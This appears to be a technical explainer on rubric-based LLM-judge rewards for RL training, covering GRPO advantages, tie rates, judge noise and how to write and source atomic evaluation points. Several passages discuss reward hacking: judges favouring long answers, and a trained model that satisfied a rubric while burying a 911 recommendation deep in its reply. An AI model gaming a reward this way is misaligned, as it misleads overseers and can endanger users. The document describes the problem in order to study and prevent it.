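# Atomic evaluation points for LLM-judged rewards: writing, extracting and testing criteria that separate good answers from bad

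## How a judge's verdicts become a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. Some procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the result with a known answer or running the code against tests. Nobody can write such a program for a patient's question about chest pain or for a short story, because good answers may have hardly a sentence in common and a bad answer can look very much like a good one. Developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, to score these answers.

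One widely used method of judging answers gives the judge a list of short criteria for each prompt, and the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each one. Each criterion is an evaluation point (papers also write "rubric item" or "checklist item", and "rubric" for the whole list with its weights). The judge's yes or no on one point for one answer is a verdict. A point should be atomic, meaning that it is a single yes-or-no question that can be answered without settling another. It should also be discriminative, meaning that better and worse answers to the same prompt get different verdicts on it.

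### From single scores to lists

Automatic scoring of free text once meant counting the words an answer shared with a reference answer, which tracked human preferences poorly, as Wolfe recounts in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. After the release of GPT-4, researchers began to prompt a strong model to rate an answer on a scale or to pick the better of two. For training, the reward usually came from a reward model, a network fitted to many human choices between pairs of answers. Either way, a single number combined accuracy, completeness and tone, so nobody could tell from it why one answer got a 7 and another an 8. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace the move to explicit criteria from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which one fixed set of written principles guided a model's feedback on every prompt, to Rule Based Rewards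 (2024), which used combinations of plain-language rules directly as rewards for safe behaviour. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, used a separate list of criteria written by physicians to evaluate answers in each conversation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such prompt-specific lists as the training reward. Wolfe doubts that any single paper deserves credit for this shift, since prompts for judges had been growing more detailed for years.

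### The weighted sum

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the common arrangement. For every point, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and that one point, writes a short critique and then returns true or false. Eight answers and ten points therefore cost eighty calls to the judge for a single prompt. A weighted sum turns the verdicts into a reward:

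r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here zₖ is 1 if the answer meets point k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight of that point. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every desirable point and commits no fault scores 1, however long the list.

Faults get negative weights. If a list has five desirable points of weight 1 and one fault of weight −1, an answer that meets all five points but also commits the fault scores 4/5, and an answer that only commits the fault scores −1/5. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. (Reward hacking is a rise in reward without the improvement that the reward should measure.) Under this variant, the same two answers score 5/6 and 0. For any one prompt, the variant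 only scales and shifts the first formula's scores, which makes no difference to the training method that most of this research uses. Methods that do more than add up the verdicts can change the outcome, and they have their own literature.

An invented example will serve for the arithmetic. The prompt is "Why does ice float on water?", and the list has five points of equal weight:

1. Ice is less dense than liquid water.
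2. Water expands on freezing.
3. Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice.
4. A floating body displaces its own weight of water.
5. About nine tenths of the ice lies below the surface.

The policy writes four answers. Answer A meets all five points, B meets points 1 to 4, C meets 1 to 3, and D meets 1 and 2. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

### Why only differences inside the group count

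The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, called the answer group, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The effect of a reward of 0.6 on the policy therefore depends on the rewards the other answers received. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trained an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward and compared each answer with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need this network. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16, and Zhang and colleagues 8.

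An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one, within limits on how much a single update can change it. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the update doesn't identify which sentence earned the points. The policy can learn that only from many answers, some with the sentence and some without it.

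For the four answers about ice, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.224.

| Answer | Points met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 1–4 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 1–3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 1–2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

(These figures divide the squared deviations by four, the number of answers. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on limiting the size of policy updates, lists the choice of convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

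Answer D is correct but incomplete, and training makes it less likely because the other answers in its group scored higher. In a weaker group, where two other answers meet one point each and the last meets none, the rewards would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and D's advantage would be +1.41, even though its text and reward are unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO is often run with far more samples per prompt than other methods because an answer's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to the others in its group.

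Adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof: the added amount cancels when the mean is subtracted, and the multiplier cancels in the division. If every answer meets every point, the policy therefore learns nothing from the prompt, even if the judge makes no mistakes. This would happen if the five points about ice were replaced with three vague ones, "addresses the question", "is accurate" and "is clear". All four answers would meet all three, so all four rewards would be 1.0 and every advantage would be zero.

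Adding the vague points to the original five changes the rewards to 1.0, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.625, but the advantages stay exactly the same as in the table, and scoring takes twelve more calls to the judge. Points like these are common in practice. Across four datasets and three policies, Yazdani and colleagues found that every answer in a group received the same verdict on a point between 52% and 81% of the time, so most of the judging in those runs had no effect on how the answers in a group compared.

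A point can also provide no training signal for one model and a useful signal for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward can produce arbitrarily slow improvement if its variance is low across the answers the model actually writes. A less accurate reward with higher variance can then improve the model faster. Because the same reward can have high variance for one model and low variance for another, reading a list of points isn't enough to establish how well it separates answers.

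### Ties and uniform groups

Two statistics describe how much separation a reward provides. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that receive the same reward, averaged over groups. The share of uniform groups is the proportion of groups in which all answers receive the same reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight answers, six of which score 0.8 while the other two score 0.6 and 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 tie, so the tie rate is 53.6%. But the group is not uniform, so it still provides a training signal.

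In the ice example, the five-point list ties none of the six pairs, and the vague list ties all six, which makes the group uniform. A list with only points 1 to 3 ties three pairs, because A, B and C all score 1.0. The five-point list can still hide real differences between answers, because five equally weighted points allow only six possible rewards. An answer that meets points 1, 2 and 4 gets the same 0.6 as C, although it explains buoyancy and C explains the lattice.

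Zhang and colleagues measured tie rates of 26% to 38% over the first 80 training steps, and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. They used one judge call per point, with a critique before each verdict, and trained policies with under two billion parameters. Yazdani and colleagues found that 5.8% of pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts, in groups of eight. In a separate measurement on RaR-Science, a public set of science questions with machine-written lists, 60.2% of pairs tied. Lists, judges and policies all differ between these measurements, so a tie rate is best compared with another from the same set-up. Group size has little effect on the tie rate. On the medical prompts, it stayed between 5.6% and 5.9% as the group grew from 2 answers to 32, as one would expect of a share of pairs. Larger groups do reduce the chance that every answer ties at once.

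Uniform groups are the worse failure. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls them silent groups. The standard deviation of their rewards is zero, so the formula for the advantage is undefined and the prompt contributes no gradient, that is, no direction in which to change the model. To avoid such groups, *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for tasks with checkable answers, samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. As the policy improves, it gets every answer right on more of the prompts, so fewer prompts remain usable.

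Partial credit from a list of points can restore a training signal in some groups whose attempts all earned the same reward. *ARBOR* (2026) tried this with search agents, models that look up information over several steps. When the agents' search behaviour was scored against written criteria, in addition to the final answer, rewards differed within 32% to 42% of the previously uniform groups. The gain was largest where every attempt had failed, presumably because some failed searches are more sensible than others.

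### When a small difference becomes a large push

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size when one answer scores differently from an otherwise uniform group. With the earlier list of only points 1 to 3, A, B and C score 1.0 and D, which misses one point, scores 0.67. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three answers and −1.73 for D. If D had missed all three points and scored 0, its advantage would still have been −1.73.

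*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items, calculates a worst case for this problem when rewards are fractions. Suppose 40 people have named items they like. If one recommendation in a group matches an item that only one person named, it can receive the same advantage as a recommendation that matches an item all 40 named. One training run with such fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but with a control on length, the method trained without trouble.

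A judge's mistake can distort the reward. Suppose the four answers are equally good, but the judge wrongly denies D one point. D then gets −1.73, the full penalty. Yazdani and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, and *OR Else* sets a minimum for it, but both do so to prevent division by zero or nearly zero. A tiny constant makes no practical difference when one verdict moves the reward by a third.

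### What makes a reward clear and reliable

A reward is clear if it separates the answers in a group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives as its first design requirement that the reward should have non-zero variance whenever answers differ in quality. Equally good answers should tie, but a judge that gave random verdicts on a long list of criteria would produce very few ties. A low tie rate is therefore useful only if the reward is also reliable, meaning that it separates the answers repeatably and for the right reason.

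Judge noise is the variation in score when the same judge scores the same answer again. *RAR^2* (2026) splits the variance of the verdicts on a point into this noise and the stable contrast between answers. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given answer on that point, the contrast is the variance of q across answers, and the noise is the average of q(1 − q). Suppose the judge passes A and B on point 4, about displacement, 90% of the time, and C and D 10% of the time. The contrast is 0.16 and the noise is 0.09, for a total of 0.25. If the judge passes every answer half the time on a vaguer point, such as "explains vividly", the contrast is 0 and the noise is 0.25, so the total is the same. A single round of verdicts can therefore vary as much on the useless point as on the useful one, and the same answers have to be judged several times to tell the two points apart.

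*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, applies the same reasoning to whole scores. It estimates the noise, subtracts it from the variance within a group, and compares the remainder with the noise. A ratio near one means that real differences and judging noise are about the same size.

A judge can be consistent on single verdicts and still rank answers inconsistently. When Yazdani and colleagues repeated the judging, two verdicts on the same point and answer matched about 95% of the time, but only about 71% of the answer pairs that the weighted sum had separated kept their order across the repetitions. Small errors add up over a list of points. If each of ten verdicts has a 95% chance of coming out the same way and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Many pairs are only a point or two apart, so one changed verdict can erase or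 reverse the difference.

It is harder to check that a reward ranks answers for the right reason, because a faulty reward can be perfectly repeatable. Judges tend to favour long answers. In the ice example, A is probably the longest answer and D the shortest, so a judge that rewarded only length would return the same order as the five points every time. Exposing that fault would take a long answer full of padding. The list also has a weakness. A beats B only through point 5, which is true of floating ice but hardly a reason why it floats, and a policy trained on this list will learn to add it.

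*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) shows that a reward can separate answers during training without being useful for the task. With sparse rewards, only about 6.5% of answer groups gave a meaningful gradient. A denser reward, built from signals about document retrieval, solved that problem but did not fix performance on the task. Of the configurations compared, only the one that added criteria drawn from subject experts improved retrieval at both depths measured.

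## How to write a single evaluation point

The wording of a point can cause both noisy verdicts and credit for the wrong reason. A writer usually starts with a loose criterion, such as "explains the physics properly" or "covers the diagnosis and the follow-up", and has to turn it into questions that a judge can answer yes or no. Published guides agree on most of the steps but give less advice on when to stop splitting a criterion into smaller points.

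### From a loose requirement to a point

The first step is to check whether a point combines more than one requirement. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a point is atomic if it contains "exactly one independently fail-able requirement", so a writer can test a point by asking whether an answer could meet one part and miss another. A point that asks for George Washington as the first US president and also for his two terms in office fails this test, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) splits it in two. An answer that names Washington but omits the terms then earns half the credit instead of none. Judges also handle compound points badly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, about a third of the credits that a stronger panel of judges rejected were for compound points that the answer had met only in part.

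Some facts should stay together in one evaluation point. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives models a style guide for writing points, which keeps the longitude and latitude of Tokyo's Imperial Palace together because neither is much use without the other.

A point should contain the expected answer. To apply "mentions the capital city of Canada", the judge has to recall the capital, whereas with "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" it only has to read. The judge that Tkachenko and colleagues use sees only the answer being graded and one point, not the prompt, so every name, date and unit has to be in the point. Their guide rejects "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x" because it leaves out the company and the year. If several answers are acceptable, the point should list them all. A wrong fact in a point rewards the policy for repeating it, so the writing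 instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) allow specific facts only when the writer is highly certain of them.

The writer also has to decide whether an answer must state the claim outright. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which uses language models to score students' answers, tells the judge in its German grading prompt to count content only if it is clearly recognisable in the answer. Synonyms, standard abbreviations and spelling mistakes are fine if the meaning is beyond doubt, but the judge may not fill in anything implied or count a claim that the student mentions only to reject. In doubtful cases the judge must answer no. Under this rule, "ice takes up more room than the water it came from" meets a point about expansion, but "that's why pipes burst in winter" does not, although most readers would make the connection. A concise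 answer therefore loses credit for leaving the obvious unsaid.

Counts and thresholds also need to be specific. "Gives several examples" becomes "gives at least three examples". A judge can't tell whether an answer of 10% satisfies "states that water expands by about 9% on freezing", so "gives a figure between 8% and 10%" is better. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) accepts words such as "clear" if the point defines them, for instance by counting an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example.

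An evaluation point can be too precise. If it requires three examples when the prompt didn't ask for three, a good answer with two unfairly loses credit. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for faults in the 1,135 physician-written points of HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 clinical conversations. By majority vote, the models judged that 55.9% of the points were too rigid or graded the wrong thing, and that only 11.3% bundled several requirements. The models often disagreed about which points were faulty, so these figures are rough, but they don't suggest that bundling is the most common problem.

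Finally, the judge must be able to decide the point from the answer and the material it receives. Aich and colleagues give the example of a task with thirty invoices and the point "Totals are correct". The point is clearly worded, but without a list of the correct totals the judge would have to do all the sums itself. Similarly, a judge without web access can't check "The links work". When the same researchers planted known faults in expert-written lists and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them, it was right 56.7% of the time overall, but never for the 60 lists whose points lacked the facts needed to check them. As a fallback, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lets the judge return "cannot assess", and the user chooses whether the point then drops out of the score or counts as a failure.

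Some points will still combine several requirements. HealthBench tells the judge to pass such a point only if the answer meets every requirement, but the answer need not include every example introduced by "such as". "Mentions fever and a stiff neck" therefore requires both, while "mentions warning signs such as fever and a stiff neck" does not. The second wording also leaves the judge to decide which unlisted signs count. A writer who wants only the listed signs to count should write "mentions at least one of the following".

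### Splitting a "because"

The requirement "Explains that water expands on freezing because hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice" contains two facts and a causal link. An answer can give either fact without the other, so the obvious split is "States that water expands on freezing" and "States that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in an open lattice". These are points 2 and 3 of the ice list in the previous section, but they leave out the causal link.

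Four new answers show the damage. Answer E gives both facts and connects them. F gives both facts but blames the expansion on air trapped in the water. G states only that water expands on freezing, and H mentions neither fact. With equal weights, four ways of writing the requirement produce these scores:

| Answer | One joined point | Two facts | Expansion and its reason | Two facts and the reason |
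|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: both facts, correctly linked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F: both facts, wrong cause | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| G: expansion only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| H: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joined point can't separate F, G and H. Splitting it into two facts gives partial credit, but F now gets full marks for a wrong explanation. Adding the reason as a third point removes every tie, which looks like the best result until one compares F with G. F scores twice as much as G, and the extra credit comes from a fact that F failed to use. The version with the expansion and its reason still ties F with G, but it never ranks a wrong explanation above a merely incomplete one. After the other rules, it reads:

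1. States that water expands when it freezes. Any wording that gives ice a larger volume than the water it formed from counts.
2. Gives the open lattice of molecules in ice as the reason why water expands on freezing. "Molecules spaced further apart in a fixed pattern" also counts.

The second point doesn't require the answer to name hydrogen bonds. For a chemistry course, the writer would put them back inside the same point, because they matter here only as part of the explanation. Points 1 and 2 are not duplicates, even though an answer that meets point 2 will almost always meet point 1. Aich and colleagues likewise treat "valid JSON" (a standard data format) and "has the required keys" as separate checks on computer output, even though the second depends on the first. The judge can still decide point 2 without knowing the verdict on point 1, because point 2 states the expansion itself.

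### Faults to avoid

A point about a fault is naturally written as "Does not ...", but an empty answer passes it. "Does not blame trapped air for the expansion" would give H the same credit as E. Tkachenko and colleagues use a model to flag points like this in their lists, then remove them. Their instructions to the model also show how to write a better point, for example by replacing "Does not fabricate data" with a requirement to use the values in the prompt for the calculation. The ice question doesn't need the point about trapped air, because F already fails point 2.

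Not every fault has a positive counterpart. Tkachenko and colleagues leave necessary safety prohibitions and common misconceptions as they are, and their style guide accepts a point against giving a specific pair of Beijing coordinates for the Imperial Palace. The wording can still be positive if the point describes the fault as something to look for, as in "Gives trapped air as the reason why water expands on freezing". The scoring then counts the fault against the answer. Yazdani and colleagues ask the judge whether the fault is present and record a 1 if it is absent. If the point has a weight of −1 instead, F drops from 0.5 to 0 and G stays at 0.5, which finally puts them in the right order.

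*RubricHub* (2026), a large set of machine-written lists of evaluation points, offers some evidence that points penalizing faults are risky in training. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 on HealthBench after training only on points for desirable qualities, against 63.2 when the lists also contained penalties. The paper's explanation is that judges are less accurate on negative points. The experiment removed the penalties but did not test rewording them, so it supports using few penalties but does not show whether positive wording would have closed the gap.

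### Does splitting help the judge?

Researchers scored text with small yes-or-no checks before they used such checks as rewards. FActScore (2023) split a long generated text into atomic facts and checked each one against a knowledge source. According to *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026), InfoBench divided each instruction into pass-or-fail requirements and reported the share that the answer met. In 2024, TICK had a language model write a checklist for each instruction, and CheckEval turned broad qualities such as coherence into yes-or-no questions. Many later papers assumed that splitting an evaluation into small checks makes judges more accurate.

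That assumption is hard to test because judges told to split often also receive longer and more careful instructions, which might explain any improvement. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four prompts with similarly detailed instructions. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported in a single call. The first prompt had the judge assess the whole answer against a short rubric. The second had it split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. The third had it split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covered each one, and the fourth had it split both.

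The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidates per question. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference. The other was a common misconception for TruthfulQA, the first half of the expected answers for ASQA (ambiguous questions with several correct readings), and the first half of a list for QAMPARI. The table gives the percentage of labels each judge got right.

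| Dataset | Judge | Whole answer | Candidate split | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0 | 56.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8 | 55.0 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| ASQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 | 71.5 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 92.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
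| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 99.3 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet 4.6 | 99.5 | 96.3 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 94.5 | 97.5 | – | – |

On ASQA and QAMPARI, splitting the candidate was worse than not splitting for every judge, and it used more tokens. The losses came mostly from incomplete answers. For example, one reference gives two dates for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, 1923 for the start of construction and 1928 for the start of work on the arch. The candidate gave only the first. A judge that checks the candidate's claims finds that date in the reference and returns "supported" without checking for the second. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the candidate, 46.5%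 when it judged the whole answer and 87% when it split the reference.

Splitting the reference beat the whole-answer judge on ASQA by 12.5 to 21.3 points and used 28–29% more tokens. On QAMPARI the two did equally well, but splitting used 63–69% more tokens. Splitting the candidate did slightly better than the whole-answer judge on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges.

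Zhang also tested other explanations on small samples. With Opus 4.6 and 50 ASQA answers, three wordings of the candidate-splitting prompt all scored 78%, including one that asked for completeness, while three whole-answer wordings scored 88–94%. Changing the output limit did not change the ranking. But when whole-answer judges had to fill in the claim lists from the splitting prompt, without splitting anything, their scores fell to 80% for Opus 4.6 and 62% for GPT-4.1, only a little above the judges that did split. Much of the loss may therefore come from the form the judge fills in rather than the splitting itself.

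A list of evaluation points, like a split reference, sets out in advance what an answer should contain. The split reference's ASQA result is therefore encouraging, but that test suited it unusually well because half the expected content was missing by construction. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers as correct though not exhaustive, the ranking reversed, and splitting the reference came last for all three judges. On 100 answers freshly written by two models, it labelled only 19–36% of the full answers as supported. Some of those answers really were incomplete, so the labels are noisy. Still, turning every sentence of a reference into a point is likely to penalise good answers for leaving out unnecessary details.

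### Splitting the points themselves

Dixit and Hosseini took points of the form "all of the following" or "at least one of the following", split each into separate points that shared its weight, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting an "all of" point should raise scores, because partial answers start to earn credit. Splitting an "at least one of" point should lower them, because one item no longer earns full credit.

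On the HealthBench Professional conversations that contained compound evaluation points, splitting the "all of" kind raised scores by 18.9 points, while splitting the "at least one of" kind lowered them by 8.2 to 15.9. Splitting has the opposite effect on penalties. On a mental-health benchmark where 53% of the "at least one of" evaluation points were penalties, splitting all the compound ones raised most models' scores.

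The ranking of six models stayed the same throughout. This is less reassuring for training than for benchmarks. A model's rank is based on scores averaged over hundreds of prompts, but GRPO compares a handful of answers to one prompt, so a change in the credit for a single point can create or break a tie. The experiment also can't show which scoring was right. A physician who writes "recommends at least one of the following painkillers" may mean exactly that, and splitting the point would reward an answer for recommending all of them.

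### What over-splitting costs

The best evidence on lost connections comes from training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts and tested against physicians' criteria that the training had not used. Before this training, the model scored 54.1. It scored 26.0 after training on points that were scored one by one and added up. It scored 34.9 when trained on identically worded points in groups that counted only if the answer met every point. Grouping therefore recovered about a third of the loss, and something else accounts for the rest. In science, the same regrouping recovered at most 3.2 points of the score.

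The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points when the evaluation points counted separately, and lowered it by 0.3 when they counted in groups. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points with separate counting. One answer from the trained model first mentioned calling 911 after more than 2,000 characters. That answer would still satisfy an evaluation point that requires only a recommendation to make an emergency call, even though the patient needs to read that recommendation first.

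Splitting also produces trivial points. "Mentions ice" is atomic, but every answer to the ice question will meet it. Tkachenko and colleagues drop requirements that any plausible answer would satisfy and aim for the fewest points that suffice. *RubricHub* limits each list to between 3 and 25 points.

Double counting is harder to spot. In the five-point ice list, points 1 and 2 reward nearly the same knowledge, because if a given mass of water expands on freezing, ice must be less dense than water. Aich and colleagues suggest removing one of the points and asking whether the list still evaluates the same things. A topic also counts three times as much as before if its point is split into three and each part keeps the original weight. Dividing the original weight among the parts avoids this. It also cuts the variance due to noise to a third if each part is as noisy as the original point and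 their errors are independent.

More points mean more work for the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch's system makes a separate call for each point, so the number of calls per answer is the number of judges times the number of points. Splitting one point into three then adds 16 calls for a group of eight answers with one judge, or 48 with three judges. A possible compromise is to keep the larger point and let the judge return "part" as well as "yes" and "no", as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* does. The judge then has to decide how much is enough for "part", which brings back some of the vagueness that splitting removes.

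Automatic checks may encourage writers to produce compound points. When Aich and colleagues deliberately merged points, the points' average relevance score rose, because a merged point relates to more of the task. A system that writes points to maximise such a score will drift towards compound ones.

### A test for any point

These questions catch most of the faults above. The fourth comes from the style checks of Tkachenko and colleagues, and the fifth from Aich and colleagues.

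1. Could someone who has seen only the point and the answer decide it, without looking anything up?
2. Could an answer meet one part and fail another? If so, split the point, unless the parts are worthless alone or the link between them is what matters.
3. Would an empty answer pass, or every plausible one? If so, reword the point or drop it.
4. Is there a plausible wrong answer that would pass, or a right one that would fail?
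5. If the point disappeared, would anything go unchecked?

Point 4 of the ice list, "A floating body displaces its own weight of water", fails only the fourth question. A correct answer that explains floating by density alone fails the point, while an answer that recites the displacement rule and then says ice floats because it is cold passes. Tkachenko and colleagues would drop such a point, rewrite it, or give it the lowest weight.

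## Drawing points from experts, reference answers and documents

A clearly worded point can still check the wrong thing, so its writer needs a good source for the content. Experts, reference answers, documents and people's reasons for preferring one answer to another can all supply points before the policy has written anything. (Comparing the policy's own answers can supply more later.)

### Expert authors

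*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 points for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The weights run from −10 to +10. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 34 "consensus criteria", which many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's points to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Of the 41,180 points used, 85% were specific to one conversation, and 70% described content that an answer should contain rather than avoid. The number of points per conversation ranged from 2 to 48. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, has exactly 30 points for every case, which is probably hard to reach when the case is simple.

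Physicians know which omissions are dangerous, but their time is expensive and they don't always agree. When physicians graded answers against the consensus criteria, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority. Experts can also write faulty points, if the five models that judged more than half of HealthBench Professional's points faulty were roughly right.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 prompts that test whether a model follows complicated instructions. An annotator writes a prompt, or talks with a model for several turns and then writes the last request. The prompt is kept only if the model's reply breaks an instruction. The same annotator then divides the instructions into up to 20 separately checkable points, and other people review the list over several rounds. The points stay close to what the annotator meant by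 the prompt because the same person writes both. Each list also probably contains a point that a real answer gets wrong, because a model broke an instruction in every prompt that was kept.

One of their lists is for a request about hiking trails in the Ozarks. It has points for recommending five to eight hikes, ordering them from shortest to longest, giving times in a set format, and putting each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header. An answer whose headers were only bold failed the header point, although it had done part of what the user wanted.

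Experts can't write lists for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained a model, Llama 4 Maverick, on several thousand expert lists and had it write the rest. They measured its lists by F1, which combines the share of its points that experts had also written with the share of the experts' points that it found. Training raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790. If the two shares are about equal, roughly one in five points on each list still has no counterpart on the other. Training a policy with the model's lists and a specially trained judge raised the proportion of AdvancedIF prompts on which the policy met every point from 51.4% to 58.1%, but the experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the lists.

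### A reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write lists of points for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The model received each question with a reference answer, which it was told to treat as ideal but not exhaustive. It had to write 7 to 20 points, each with a short title, a weight, and a one-sentence description that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. Essential points, which an answer must meet to be valid, had a weight of 5. Important points had 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. "Pitfalls", meaning common mistakes or omissions, had −1 or −2. The lists averaged only 7.5 points, so most were near the minimum length.

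The lists then went directly into training. The verdicts were added up using fixed weights for each category instead of the model's numbers: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. A positive weight for pitfalls works only if they describe good behavior, such as "avoids misinformation", but the model was instructed to begin their descriptions with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One published pitfall is that the answer does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's acidosis too fast. With a positive weight, an answer would score higher for leaving those risks out, so anyone reusing the lists should check the sign of every pitfall.

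A reference answer may supply very few of the points on a list. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, what role solubility constants play, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. Only the first of the list's seven points comes from that sentence. The model took the other six from the question and its own knowledge. One of these gives credit for explaining what immulcifiers do, so the misspelling is now part of the reward. Another, on the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents, largely repeats a point about polarity.

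The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of scoring. In one, the judge decided each point separately, and a weighted sum of the verdicts gave the reward. In the other, the judge read the answer with the whole list and gave one rating from 1 to 10. They compared these rewards with three baselines: a 1–10 rating without a list, a 1–10 rating against the reference answer, and a fixed list of four general points for every question.

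The single rating with the list did best overall. Compared with the rating without a list, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its advantage over the rating against a reference answer was small. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain there may come from learning what this judge scores highly, but that wouldn't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions.

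A further experiment gives better evidence about where lists should come from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts that already had physicians' lists, and tested on 1,000 others. The judge gave one overall rating in all three versions that used a list.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Rating without list or reference | 23.9% |
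| Rating against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written list, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' list | 34.8% |
| Machine-written list, from the reference | 35.9% |

Using a list written from the question alone raised the score by about 8 points over the bare rating, and access to the reference answer added about 4 more. Physicians' lists did no better than machine-written ones, even though the test used physicians' points. The 1.1-point difference is too small to mean much. In another of the paper's comparisons, what appears to be the same configuration as the table's last row scored 37.2%.

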